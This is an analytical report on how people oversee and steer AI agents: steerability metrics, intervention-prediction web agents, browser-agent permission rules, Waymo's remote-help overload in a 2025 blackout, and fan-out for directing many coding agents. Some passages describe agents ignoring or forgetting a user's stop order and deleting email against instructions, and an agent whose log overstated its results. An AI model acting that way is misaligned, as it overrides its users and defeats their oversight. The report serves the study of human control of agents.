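The software behind an agent determines when a message reaches the model, but whether the agent then changes course depends on the agent itself. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as part of steerability, which it defines as an agent's "ability to expose and respond to human control signals throughout task execution". The agent should recognize which decisions matter, offer them to the user, and act on the answer, while handling the small steps by itself.

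The paper, whose full title is *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, also gives a formula for the response:

S = average of sim(τ′, τ*)

Here τ′ is what the agent does after a user steps in, τ* is a reference run that shows the change the user wanted, and sim measures their similarity. The average covers many interventions at different points. A second measure compares the points where the agent offers a choice with the points an expert would pick.

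The formula is better than a count of interruptions at measuring whether an agent follows a correction, but it has weaknesses. There may be several good ways to follow a correction, and the reference run is only one of them. An average also hides rare disasters. An agent that follows 99 corrections perfectly and ignores one order to stop deleting files scores 0.99, the same as one that follows all 100 with slight deviations. And a test that ends before the first compaction can't show whether the agent would lose a rule afterwards.

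Wang and colleagues claim that current coding agents support steerability only weakly. They argue that researchers have mostly described how developers work with agents or built tools for planning together, without working out how an agent should find and present the important decisions. As a result, they say, users must choose between full autonomy and constant supervision. This somewhat overstates the problem in today's products, since Claude Code and Codex let users redirect a run at any time, and Claude Code can present a plan for approval. But these features mainly let the user send a correction. They don't ensure that the agent stops at the right decisions, and the paper doesn't measure how well any product does this.

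Tests of this kind are starting to appear. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which builds on 165 web tasks such as shopping and managing code projects. A simulated user adds to the request, revises it or withdraws part of it while the agent is working. Software then checks whether the final result matches the changed request.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

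To the user, an agent that ignores a correction looks the same as one that hasn't received it or has forgotten it. Someone reading the log can usually tell which happened, if the log records when each message reached the model. OpenClaw keeps a full transcript on disk and can show how many times a session has been compacted.

| What happened | Evidence in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The correction arrived late | The agent kept acting while the message waited in the queue | A stop that software enforces without the model |
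| The agent did not follow it | The model received the message, and its next actions contradicted it | A block on the action, or a restart from a saved state with a better correction |
| The agent followed it and then lost it | The agent complied until a compaction | A rule stored outside the conversation |

An enforced stop works even if the model is busy or wrong, but the user has to be able to reach it. Yue had no button on her phone to kill the process, and the words she typed weren't on the list of stop commands. A stop that takes effect after three minutes also doesn't prevent the deletions made in that time.

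Restarting an agent that disregards a correction may work better than repeating the message, because the agent gets the correction before it has built on its mistake. Patel and colleagues found that it hardly matters how far back the restart goes. Given the same plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, agents repaired 79 of the 223 failed runs when they resumed from a saved state and 81 when they started over, but starting over took twice as many model calls. Without a plan, the repair rate was 4 percent, which suggests that a restart achieves little unless the correction improves too.

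VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass*, by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, advises users to put lasting rules in the agent's instruction files, which survive compaction, instead of relying on the chat. After the incident, Yue's agent said it would store her rule permanently in this way. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes automating this step with a program that extracts such rules from the conversation and keeps them separate from the summary. That would help users who don't realize, when they type a restriction, that it will need to last more than a few hours.

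A stored rule is still only text that the model reads, and the model can fail to follow it. The same maintainer points out that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and also recommends permission gates and limits on the agent's tools. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make with permission to read email but not delete it.

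## Web agents that predict when their user will step in

A user has to notice a problem before correcting an agent, and a fixed permission rule stops the agent at the same actions for everyone. A third approach is to train a model on records of when people step in, and have the agent pause where its user would probably have stopped it. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried this with 20 people and a web-browsing agent in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*.

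### Sharing a browser with an agent

The recordings come from CowPilot, a Chrome extension that Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) describe in *CowPilot*. Before each step, the agent highlights the button or text field it is about to use and gives its reason. If the user doesn't object within five seconds, the step goes ahead. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

If the user pauses the agent and takes over, the extension records their clicks and typing. A language model removes stray movements and translates the rest into the agent's own list of actions. When the user presses "resume", the agent receives a record of its own steps and the user's, so it doesn't repeat what the user has just done.

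Ou and colleagues tested the extension on 27 web tasks, with three of the researchers acting as users.

| | Tasks completed | Agent steps per task | Human steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Person with Llama 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

With GPT-4o, people did about one step per task instead of ten. With the much weaker Llama model, they completed fewer tasks than they did alone. The step counts don't include the effort of watching the agent, which is considerable when every suggestion goes ahead after five seconds.

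For the larger study, each of the 20 participants did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The resulting 400 runs, with GPT-4o as the agent, make up CowCorpus. Participants were in their twenties, and most used AI several times a day. They could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the worst runs may be missing. On average, participants took 1.6 steps per set task and 0.9 per task of their own. The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what those averages imply, so it is unclear how much of the work people did.

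### Four measures of a user's loop

Guo and colleagues count an unbroken series of human steps as one intervention. They calculate four measures for each user, across all of that user's runs:

- Intervention frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Position is the average place of the human steps in the run, where 1 is the last step.
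- Handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again.

In a hypothetical ten-step run, a user wants running shoes for under $100. The agent opens a shop, searches for shoes and starts looking at expensive ones (steps 1 to 3). The user sets the price limit and the size (steps 4 and 5). The agent opens a product page, picks a color, adds the shoes to the cart and opens the cart (steps 6 to 9). The user then presses the checkout button (step 10).

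| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2 / 10 | 0.20 |
| Intensity | 3 / 7 | 0.43 |
| Position | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 | 0.63 |
| Handback rate | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |

An intervention that includes the last step can never count as handed back, even if the user only wanted to press the final button. People who step in late will therefore tend to have low handback rates, partly because of how the rate is defined. The measures also count only actions, so a user who studies every suggestion and lets it go ahead gets the same values as one who isn't watching.

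### Four styles, and why people stepped in

The researchers used these measures to sort the participants into four groups with k-means, a method that puts people with similar values together.

| Style | How often they step in | When | Do they hand back control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom; they tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, for many steps | Fairly late | Sometimes |
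| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively, for short periods | Earlier | Nearly always |

K-means always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and dividing 20 people into four groups leaves an average of only five in each. The styles are therefore a convenient description but weak evidence that users really fall into four types. They do show that people with the same agent and controls can have very different feedback loops. Feng and colleagues' five levels, by contrast, describe what the developer allows.

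Participants stepped in for three main reasons, though the paper doesn't report how common each was. Some corrected errors, such as when the agent set a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or kept repeating an invalid action. Others stepped in because the agent's choice didn't suit them. Sometimes it had overlooked a limit they had stated, and sometimes they hadn't mentioned a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choose another. Participants also helped with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. A few took over in advance because an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

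GPT-4o is an old model, and newer agents probably get stuck on menus less often. A predictor trained on these recordings would partly predict mistakes that current agents no longer make. The toothpaste problem will remain, because even a better agent has no access to a preference that nobody has stated.

### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues used the recordings to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The model received the history of human and agent steps, a screenshot, a text outline of the page's elements, and the agent's proposed action, and output either "ask the user" or "continue". They trained two open-weight models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251 others, 37 of which were interventions. They excluded the hands-off users, who never intervened.

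Besides counting correct answers, they calculated a timing score for each intervention:

score = σ(c − 0.2 · Σd²) / σ(1)

Here c is 1 if the model asks at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, d is the distance in steps from each earlier false alarm to the intervention, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model that asks only at the right step scores 1, and one that also asks two steps too early scores 0.75. By this formula, a model that never asks would score 0.68, but the paper gives it 0, so a missed intervention evidently earns no credit.

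The published percentages are enough to work out the number of questions in this table.

| Model | Questions asked | Interventions caught, out of 37 | Steps classified correctly | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always ask | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 221 | 34 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 12 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
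| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| LLaVA 8B, trained | 17 | 8 | 81.7% | 0.201 |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The paper's main result is an improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percent over the untrained models. These figures are percentage points of step accuracy, which was very low before training. Untrained Gemma chose to ask at almost every step, so most of its gain came from learning not to ask. After training, it was exactly as accurate as a program that never asks.

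Still, half of the trained model's questions came at a step where the user had intervened, compared with 15 percent for questions asked at random. But it caught only 8 of the 37 interventions. Gemini, when given two examples and allowed to reason, caught 21 but asked 95 questions. It asked about five more needless questions for each additional intervention it caught, so it is the better choice if missing an intervention is more than about five times as bad as asking a needless question.

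The test included only 37 interventions, so small differences between models, including trained Gemma's lead over Claude in timing, mean little. The researchers put each run entirely in either the training set or the test set, but runs by the same person could appear in both. The results therefore don't show how well the models would predict interventions by people who weren't in the training set.

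Guo and colleagues also trained a separate version of LLaVA for each of the three remaining styles. Each version had the best timing for its own group, except that the hands-on version did best for takeover users. The researchers attribute this to a lack of data, since the takeover group had only 11 intervention steps.

### The live test

The researchers then added the style-specific models to the browser extension and called the result PlowPilot. The agent stayed the same, but it now asked for the user's input only when the model predicted an intervention. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new recruits tried it. All 16 followed the earlier procedure of ten set tasks and ten of their own, then answered six questions on a seven-point scale.

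Participants rated PlowPilot 36.8 percent better on average than the earlier participants had rated CowPilot. Their average rating for whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent was 5.25, up from a neutral 4.05 for CowPilot. They also gave PlowPilot 5.75 for not interrupting them unnecessarily.

These ratings are encouraging, but they mostly compare different people, because the 12 newcomers had never used CowPilot. The researchers pooled them with the four returning users after finding no significant difference between the groups. But for two of the six questions, they report only that p was above 0.01, so the difference could still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With only four people in one group, the test would also miss all but large differences.

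Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to predicting interventions, but to show that, they would have needed a third agent that asked equally often at random moments. Users may simply have been glad that they no longer had to watch every step.

### What a good prediction is worth

A user who trusts the agent to ask may stop watching, so if the agent fails to predict that the user would step in, a mistake may go uncorrected. Even a model that predicted perfectly when users step in could let mistakes through, because it learns from recordings of what users did. If a user overlooked a mistake, the model learns to continue at that step.

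People often overlook an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The code passed the checks provided, but participants knew that these covered only basic functions. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

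Suppose a web user is about as observant and would catch 39 of an agent's 100 mistakes. A perfect predictor of that user would pause at those 39 and let the other 61 through. A predictor that, like trained Gemma, predicts 22 percent of interventions would pause at about 8 of the 39. A model trained on many users could do somewhat better, because it might learn from one person to ask about a mistake that another would miss.

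Users may also be more likely to intervene right after a visible failure. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The sample is small, but alertness seems to fade quickly. A model trained on such behavior would learn to ask for input less often just when users are paying less attention.

Users who don't intervene are the hardest to interpret. Three people who tested Magentic-UI, Microsoft's experimental web agent, let a flawed result stand for different reasons. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one who noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. Another saw that it was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and trusted it anyway. A third, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, read in the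 agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although there were only two. An intervention log would look the same for all three, even though only the first was content with the result.

The CowCorpus study can test whether a model predicts interventions and whether users like the resulting agent, but not whether the agent copies its users' blind spots, because the recordings don't mark the mistakes that nobody corrected. It also can't distinguish an inattentive hands-off user from a satisfied one. Sensors may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart activity, and neither reliably showed who would find a defect, though participants who found one spent more of their time without typing, probably because they were reading. Planting known mistakes in web tasks would be a more direct test.

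### Magentic-UI: planning first, then sharing control

Before starting a task, Magentic-UI shows the user a plan in plain language, which they can edit and must accept. During the task, they can pause the agent or take over its browser at any time. The agent doesn't predict what an individual user will do. Its instructions are to ask for help only if the task is unclear or its own attempts have failed. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this rule by trying out the system, and point out that developers lack reliable data on the right moment to interrupt a user. CowCorpus provides data on when users step in, which differs somewhat from when an agent should interrupt them.

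Developers sort each type of action that may be irreversible into "always", "maybe" or "never". An "always" action needs the user's approval, a "never" action doesn't, and for a "maybe" action, such as a click, a language model decides whether to ask.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web and working with files. A language model simulated the user.

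| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who has a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

Requests for help can't account for all of the gain in the last row, since the agent asked in about 16 tasks but got about 35 more right. The simulated user also commented on the plan beforehand and supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, when the agent had none. Despite precautions, it gave away the correct answer in up to 6 percent of tasks. Real users can step in without being asked, which might help more, but they rarely have a written solution.

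In the study with 12 real users, Magentic-UI scored 74.6 out of 100 for usability, though only five said they would like to use it frequently. Seven edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add preferences, and ten changed it while the agent was working, with mixed success. So planning with the user catches some unstated preferences but doesn't replace corrections during the run.

### How commercial browser agents ask

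The main commercial browser agents decide when to ask the user for permission mostly by the type of action or website. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a default mode in the newer side panel that resembles auto mode in Claude Code. In every mode, the agent needs permission to enter sensitive information and is never allowed to make purchases.

Chrome's own agent has the user review a plan before it starts, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The agent is meant to ask again before it sends a message or submits a form. It may hand the final step of a payment to the user, who then presses "Give back task". 9to5Google reports that Chrome also asks before visiting any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. OpenAI's earlier agent required supervision on certain sites, in what OpenAI called "watch mode",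 but that product is no longer offered, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

Fixed rules like these protect an inattentive user better than a prediction does, because the agent stops before a payment even if that user has never objected to one. They work less well for minor decisions, on which people differ. Six of the 12 Magentic-UI users thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding something to a cart, while two wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary. A model of the individual user could help decide whether to ask about the cart, where a wrong guess does little harm, but it shouldn't decide whether to ask before a payment.

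## Robotaxis that ask for remote help: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A browser agent that stops to ask about a payment can usually wait for its user without harming anyone, but a robotaxi waiting for an answer may be standing in a traffic lane. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, then received more questions from its driverless cars than its staff could answer promptly, and some of the cars blocked intersections while they waited.

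### How a car asks for help

Waymo's cars drive themselves, and nobody watches them continuously. According to the company's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, a car that encounters an ambiguous situation sends a question to a shared pool of remote helpers, and a free helper with the right certification answers it. The helper may only need to say whether the car is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The software treats the answer as advice, and the helper returns to the pool. In one of Waymo's examples, a helper suggests a path, but the car has detected a cyclist about to cross it and waits until the road is clear.

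In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report cites research suggesting that a signal delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its helpers in the United States and 250 to those in the Philippines. Delay matters much less when helpers only give advice, because the car brakes and avoids collisions on its own. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February the company had used it only in training.

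Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for over 3,000 cars, or one helper for about 43 cars. It said helpers answer questions in "a matter of seconds" on average, and told Markey that the software resolves most questions before anyone replies. All seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their cars get help.

A remote helper's answer can influence a car more than the word "advice" suggests. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the car asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Software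 can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it has less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself.

### What happened on December 20

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so they halt and then take their turn. Sometimes the software also sends a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

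The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights begin to fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation that caused the outage find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
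| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire; one is still on hold ten minutes later |
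| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city gets more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo's product director told a city hearing that requests for remote help built up as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Darkness may have contributed, since the sun sets just before five in late December and the cars then faced intersections without traffic lights or street lamps.

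Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts later reported the number of stops as the number of stalled cars. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for a helper. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Over the day, Waymo's cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

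The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city considers these counts too low because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records. Its emergency dispatchers had trouble telling Waymo which cars were blocking an ambulance. They called the company's hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold, including much of a 53-minute call. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline as well, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

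The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some cars may instead have stopped because they lost their connection to the helpers. Waymo, however, attributes the delays to the number of requests.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline largely supports this. The lights had been failing for five hours before the surge, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend service. Its representatives said at the hearing that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic and that Waymo had wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

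### Why the wait grew so quickly

A simple queue shows how a helper who normally answers at once can fall minutes behind. Suppose one helper takes 30 seconds per question on average, and so can answer s = 2 questions a minute. If r questions arrive per minute, the mean wait before the helper starts on a question is

r / (s · (s − r)) minutes

| Questions per minute | Share of time the helper is busy | Mean wait | Cars waiting, on average |
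|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 seconds | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 minutes | 2.3 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 8.1 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 9.5 minutes | 18 |
| 2 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The formula gives the long-run average and assumes that questions arrive randomly and independently, that answering times follow an exponential distribution (many short answers and a few long ones), and that the helper takes questions in order. The numbers are illustrative because Waymo doesn't publish its request rate or exact answering time.

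A helper who is busy half the time still keeps some cars waiting, because questions sometimes arrive close together. If questions increase by 80 percent, from 1 to 1.8 a minute, the wait becomes nine times as long, because the helper has little spare time to catch up after a cluster. At 3 a minute, the backlog grows by one car every minute. After an hour, about 60 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait half an hour. If the rate then falls back to 1 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour. Delays can therefore outlast the surge that caused them, which may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service.

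Waymo's shared pool handles ordinary clusters of questions far better than a single helper. By the corresponding formula for 70 helpers, a car waits little more than a second on average when the helpers are busy 90 percent of the time, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. But the pool can answer at most 140 questions a minute if each takes 30 seconds. If 200 arrived each minute, 600 cars would be waiting after ten minutes.

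The power cut probably didn't produce that many questions. Even if the cars had asked once about each of the 7,000 dark signals in the 55 minutes before the suspension, they would have sent about 127 questions a minute. Seventy helpers with nothing else to do could have kept up at 30 seconds per question. Since the crossings were spread over the day, the helpers probably needed much longer than that, or only a few of them were free and certified for these questions. The cars may also have asked repeatedly or sent other questions about the traffic jams. Waymo's representatives could not tell the hearing how many extra staff the company had since hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

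City supervisors also objected to helpers being in the Philippines. The distance hardly mattered in this failure, because it added only about a tenth of a second each way to waits that lasted minutes.

### When every car asks at once

In a power cut, the queue's least realistic assumption is that the questions are independent. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1 in 400 chance of asking a question in any given minute. Together they send an average of two questions a minute, and if they get into difficulty independently, ten or more questions will arrive in the same minute only about once in two weeks. A power cut that raises each car's chance to 1 in 8 produces an average of 100 questions a minute for as long as the lights are out.

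Waymo's cars are especially prone to this because they run largely the same software, so an intersection that makes one car unsure will probably make the next one unsure too. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will see few signs of the danger, and the ratio of cars to helpers (the fan-out) can seem adequate until many cars need help at once.

Waiting cars can also cause traffic jams, which lead to new questions for the helpers. Photographs from that Saturday show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Helpers might have to free a particular car first to get the rest moving, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case. If they answer questions in the order they arrive, they could spend time on a car that can't move anyway. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage for urgent problems.

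### Letting the cars ask less often

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask fewer questions. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information about why a light is dark, so they ask for confirmation less often. The company has also set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. In the one-helper queue, halving the rate from 3 questions a minute to 1.5 cuts the wait from one that grows without limit to an average of 90 seconds. A second helper would also stop the growth, but a company can update the software across its fleet faster than it can train people.

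The danger is that some of the confirmations were preventing mistakes. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some dark intersections that day, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop may drive off when an officer wants it to wait. Power can also return street by street, leaving the blackout mark out of date. A bad rule applied fleet-wide would cause the same mistake in many places. A car that wrongly drives on may go unnoticed until it hits something, whereas a stalled car is easy to notice.

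Waymo hasn't published how often helpers correctly told a car not to go, which would be the best evidence of whether the cars needed to ask. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars handle dark signals well, but Waymo doesn't separate the crossings that a helper confirmed from the rest. Nearly all the long stops ended with the car driving on, but this is only weak evidence that the questions were unnecessary, because a helper might have usefully told the car to wait for a gap. Waymo also reports that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. The cars drove most of those miles under the old confirmation rule, so the figure doesn't show how safe they are when they ask less.

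The school bus incident in Austin shows that asking for help can also introduce mistakes. As in the off-switch game, deferring to a person helps only if the person is wrong less often than the machine. But the case doesn't show that the cars would do better alone. The software asks mainly when it is unsure, and it is probably right less often then. The Austin school district had also reported several other Waymo cars passing stopped buses, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update a month before the incident.

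Cars could also keep asking for help without depending on a quick answer. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with the helpers, but in December, cars that were still in contact and waiting for a reply stayed where they were. If they had left the intersection after a set time, more lanes would have stayed open, although pulling over is difficult once traffic has locked up.

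### New rules and later breakdowns

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Since July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. Local officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These rules address the jammed hotline, but the 30-second limit doesn't apply to the cars' requests for remote help.

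Companies must also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that this requirement covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. It would therefore exclude more than 96 percent of the long stops in December, including those in which a car blocked an intersection until a helper replied. A regulator who relied on these reports alone would miss most of the effects of an overloaded queue.

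Waymo's cars have since got stuck in groups for other reasons. On July 4, 2026, dozens were stranded in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in the city in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. These events don't test the new handling of dark traffic signals, but they suggest that preparing the software for one problem that stops many cars at once leaves the fleet exposed to others.

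Waymo has drawn a harsher response for the opposite mistake, driving on when a car should have stopped. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, California banned Waymo from its freeways from November 11 after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. In one incident, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, though nobody was hurt. A company that tells its cars to ask for remote help less often has to avoid this kind of failure as well as the traffic jams of December.

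## One person directing many agents

Waymo's remote helpers can cover for one another, but a developer with several coding agents is usually the only person those agents can ask. Roboticists call the number of agents one person can direct at once, without leaving any of them idle, the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) estimated it for people who control several robots, and Crandall and colleagues (2005) developed the method further. If an agent runs well unattended for R minutes and then needs A minutes of attention,

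fan-out = R / A + 1

If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of a person's attention, one person can direct six such agents, a fan-out of six. While the first agent runs, the person gives four minutes to each of the other five and returns to the first just as it stops.

### Why the real number is lower

The calculation works only if the agents stop one after another at regular intervals. In practice, two or three may stop together and then none for a while. The table compares perfect turn-taking with irregular timing, in which run times and attention times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and four minutes. The figures come from a new calculation that makes the same assumptions about randomness as the robotaxi queue.

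| Agents | Running on average, perfect timing | Running on average, irregular timing | Average wait for the person, irregular timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 minutes |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 minutes |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 minutes |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 10.4 minutes |

With six agents and irregular timing, the person is idle 19 percent of the time, but when an agent stops, it still waits almost six minutes on average. The queue can't grow without limit, because a waiting agent sends no further requests. But on average no more than five agents will be running, however many the person starts.

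People also need time to remember what an agent was doing. If that takes two minutes, each stop requires six minutes of attention instead of four, and the fan-out falls to 4.3. The formula counts only the time an agent runs well. If a coding agent runs for 20 minutes but starts on the wrong module after ten, the fan-out falls to 3.5, even with four minutes of attention per stop. This is easy to miss because an agent doing the wrong work looks as busy as any other.

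A person who directs as many agents as the formula allows has no time to watch any of them run. They deal only with agents that have stopped, so they no longer interrupt running agents and steer only through approval gates, questions and end reviews.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Their figures depend heavily on the definitions used, which appear in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

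| Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agents work 6 hours per employee hour | Sessions that employees ran themselves, including the hours of any sub-agents but not waits of over 30 minutes. Employee hours are the headcount times 40 per week. |
| Agents wait for human input 80% of the time | Share of the elapsed time in interactive sessions |
| Work on managing agents rose from 10% to 22% | Share of interactive sessions, estimated by a classifier from 2,000 one-line summaries |

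The six-to-one ratio measures how much agent work there is per person, which is different from fan-out, so it doesn't mean that each employee directs six agents. An employee may give one agent a job and deal only with that agent while it starts several others, called sub-agents, that add to the total. Agents can also run at night. For an employee with a 40-hour week, the ratio comes to 240 agent hours, which six agents could supply during office hours or fewer than one and a half could supply around the clock. The ratio is somewhat too high if people work more than 40 hours. In the research departments it was 19 to one.

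If an agent waits 80 percent of the time, an employee needs five open sessions to keep one of them running on average. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of this work. But the waiting time may include nights. Suppose an agent works for three hours during the day, waits a total of one hour for answers, and asks its last question just as its user goes home. If the answer comes 15 hours later, the agent has waited for 16 of 19 hours, or 84 percent, although it waited for only a quarter of the time before its user left.

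The Korean summary gives the 30-minute cutoff for the agent hours, but it's unclear whether the cutoff also applies to the 80 percent. If it does, the figure excludes nights and includes only shorter waits, which would be much stronger evidence that employees can't keep up.

Even frequent short waits may do little harm. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent draws no salary and uses hardly any computing power while it waits. Someone who keeps ten sessions open and lets eight of them wait may be using their time sensibly, because there is always finished work to review. Waiting does harm when somebody needs the result, or when the situation changes before the agent continues.

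### Too much to read

The amount of text agents produce is better evidence of a shortage of attention. Wilmers and colleagues converted it into reading time at 250 words per minute. According to Hochstein, an average week's output would take a person in marketing and communications 12 hours to read, one in legal and policy work 26 hours, and one in finance 43 hours. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

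An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through about 2 percent of this. Automated tests can check much of the code, and some of the text is probably intermediate work of no lasting interest, so nobody needs to read all of it. But the engineer still has to choose what to read, and the agents don't help much with that. One engineer in the study compared them to children who are as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents not having a good model of the engineer's goals and situation, so they can't judge when a request justifies an interruption.

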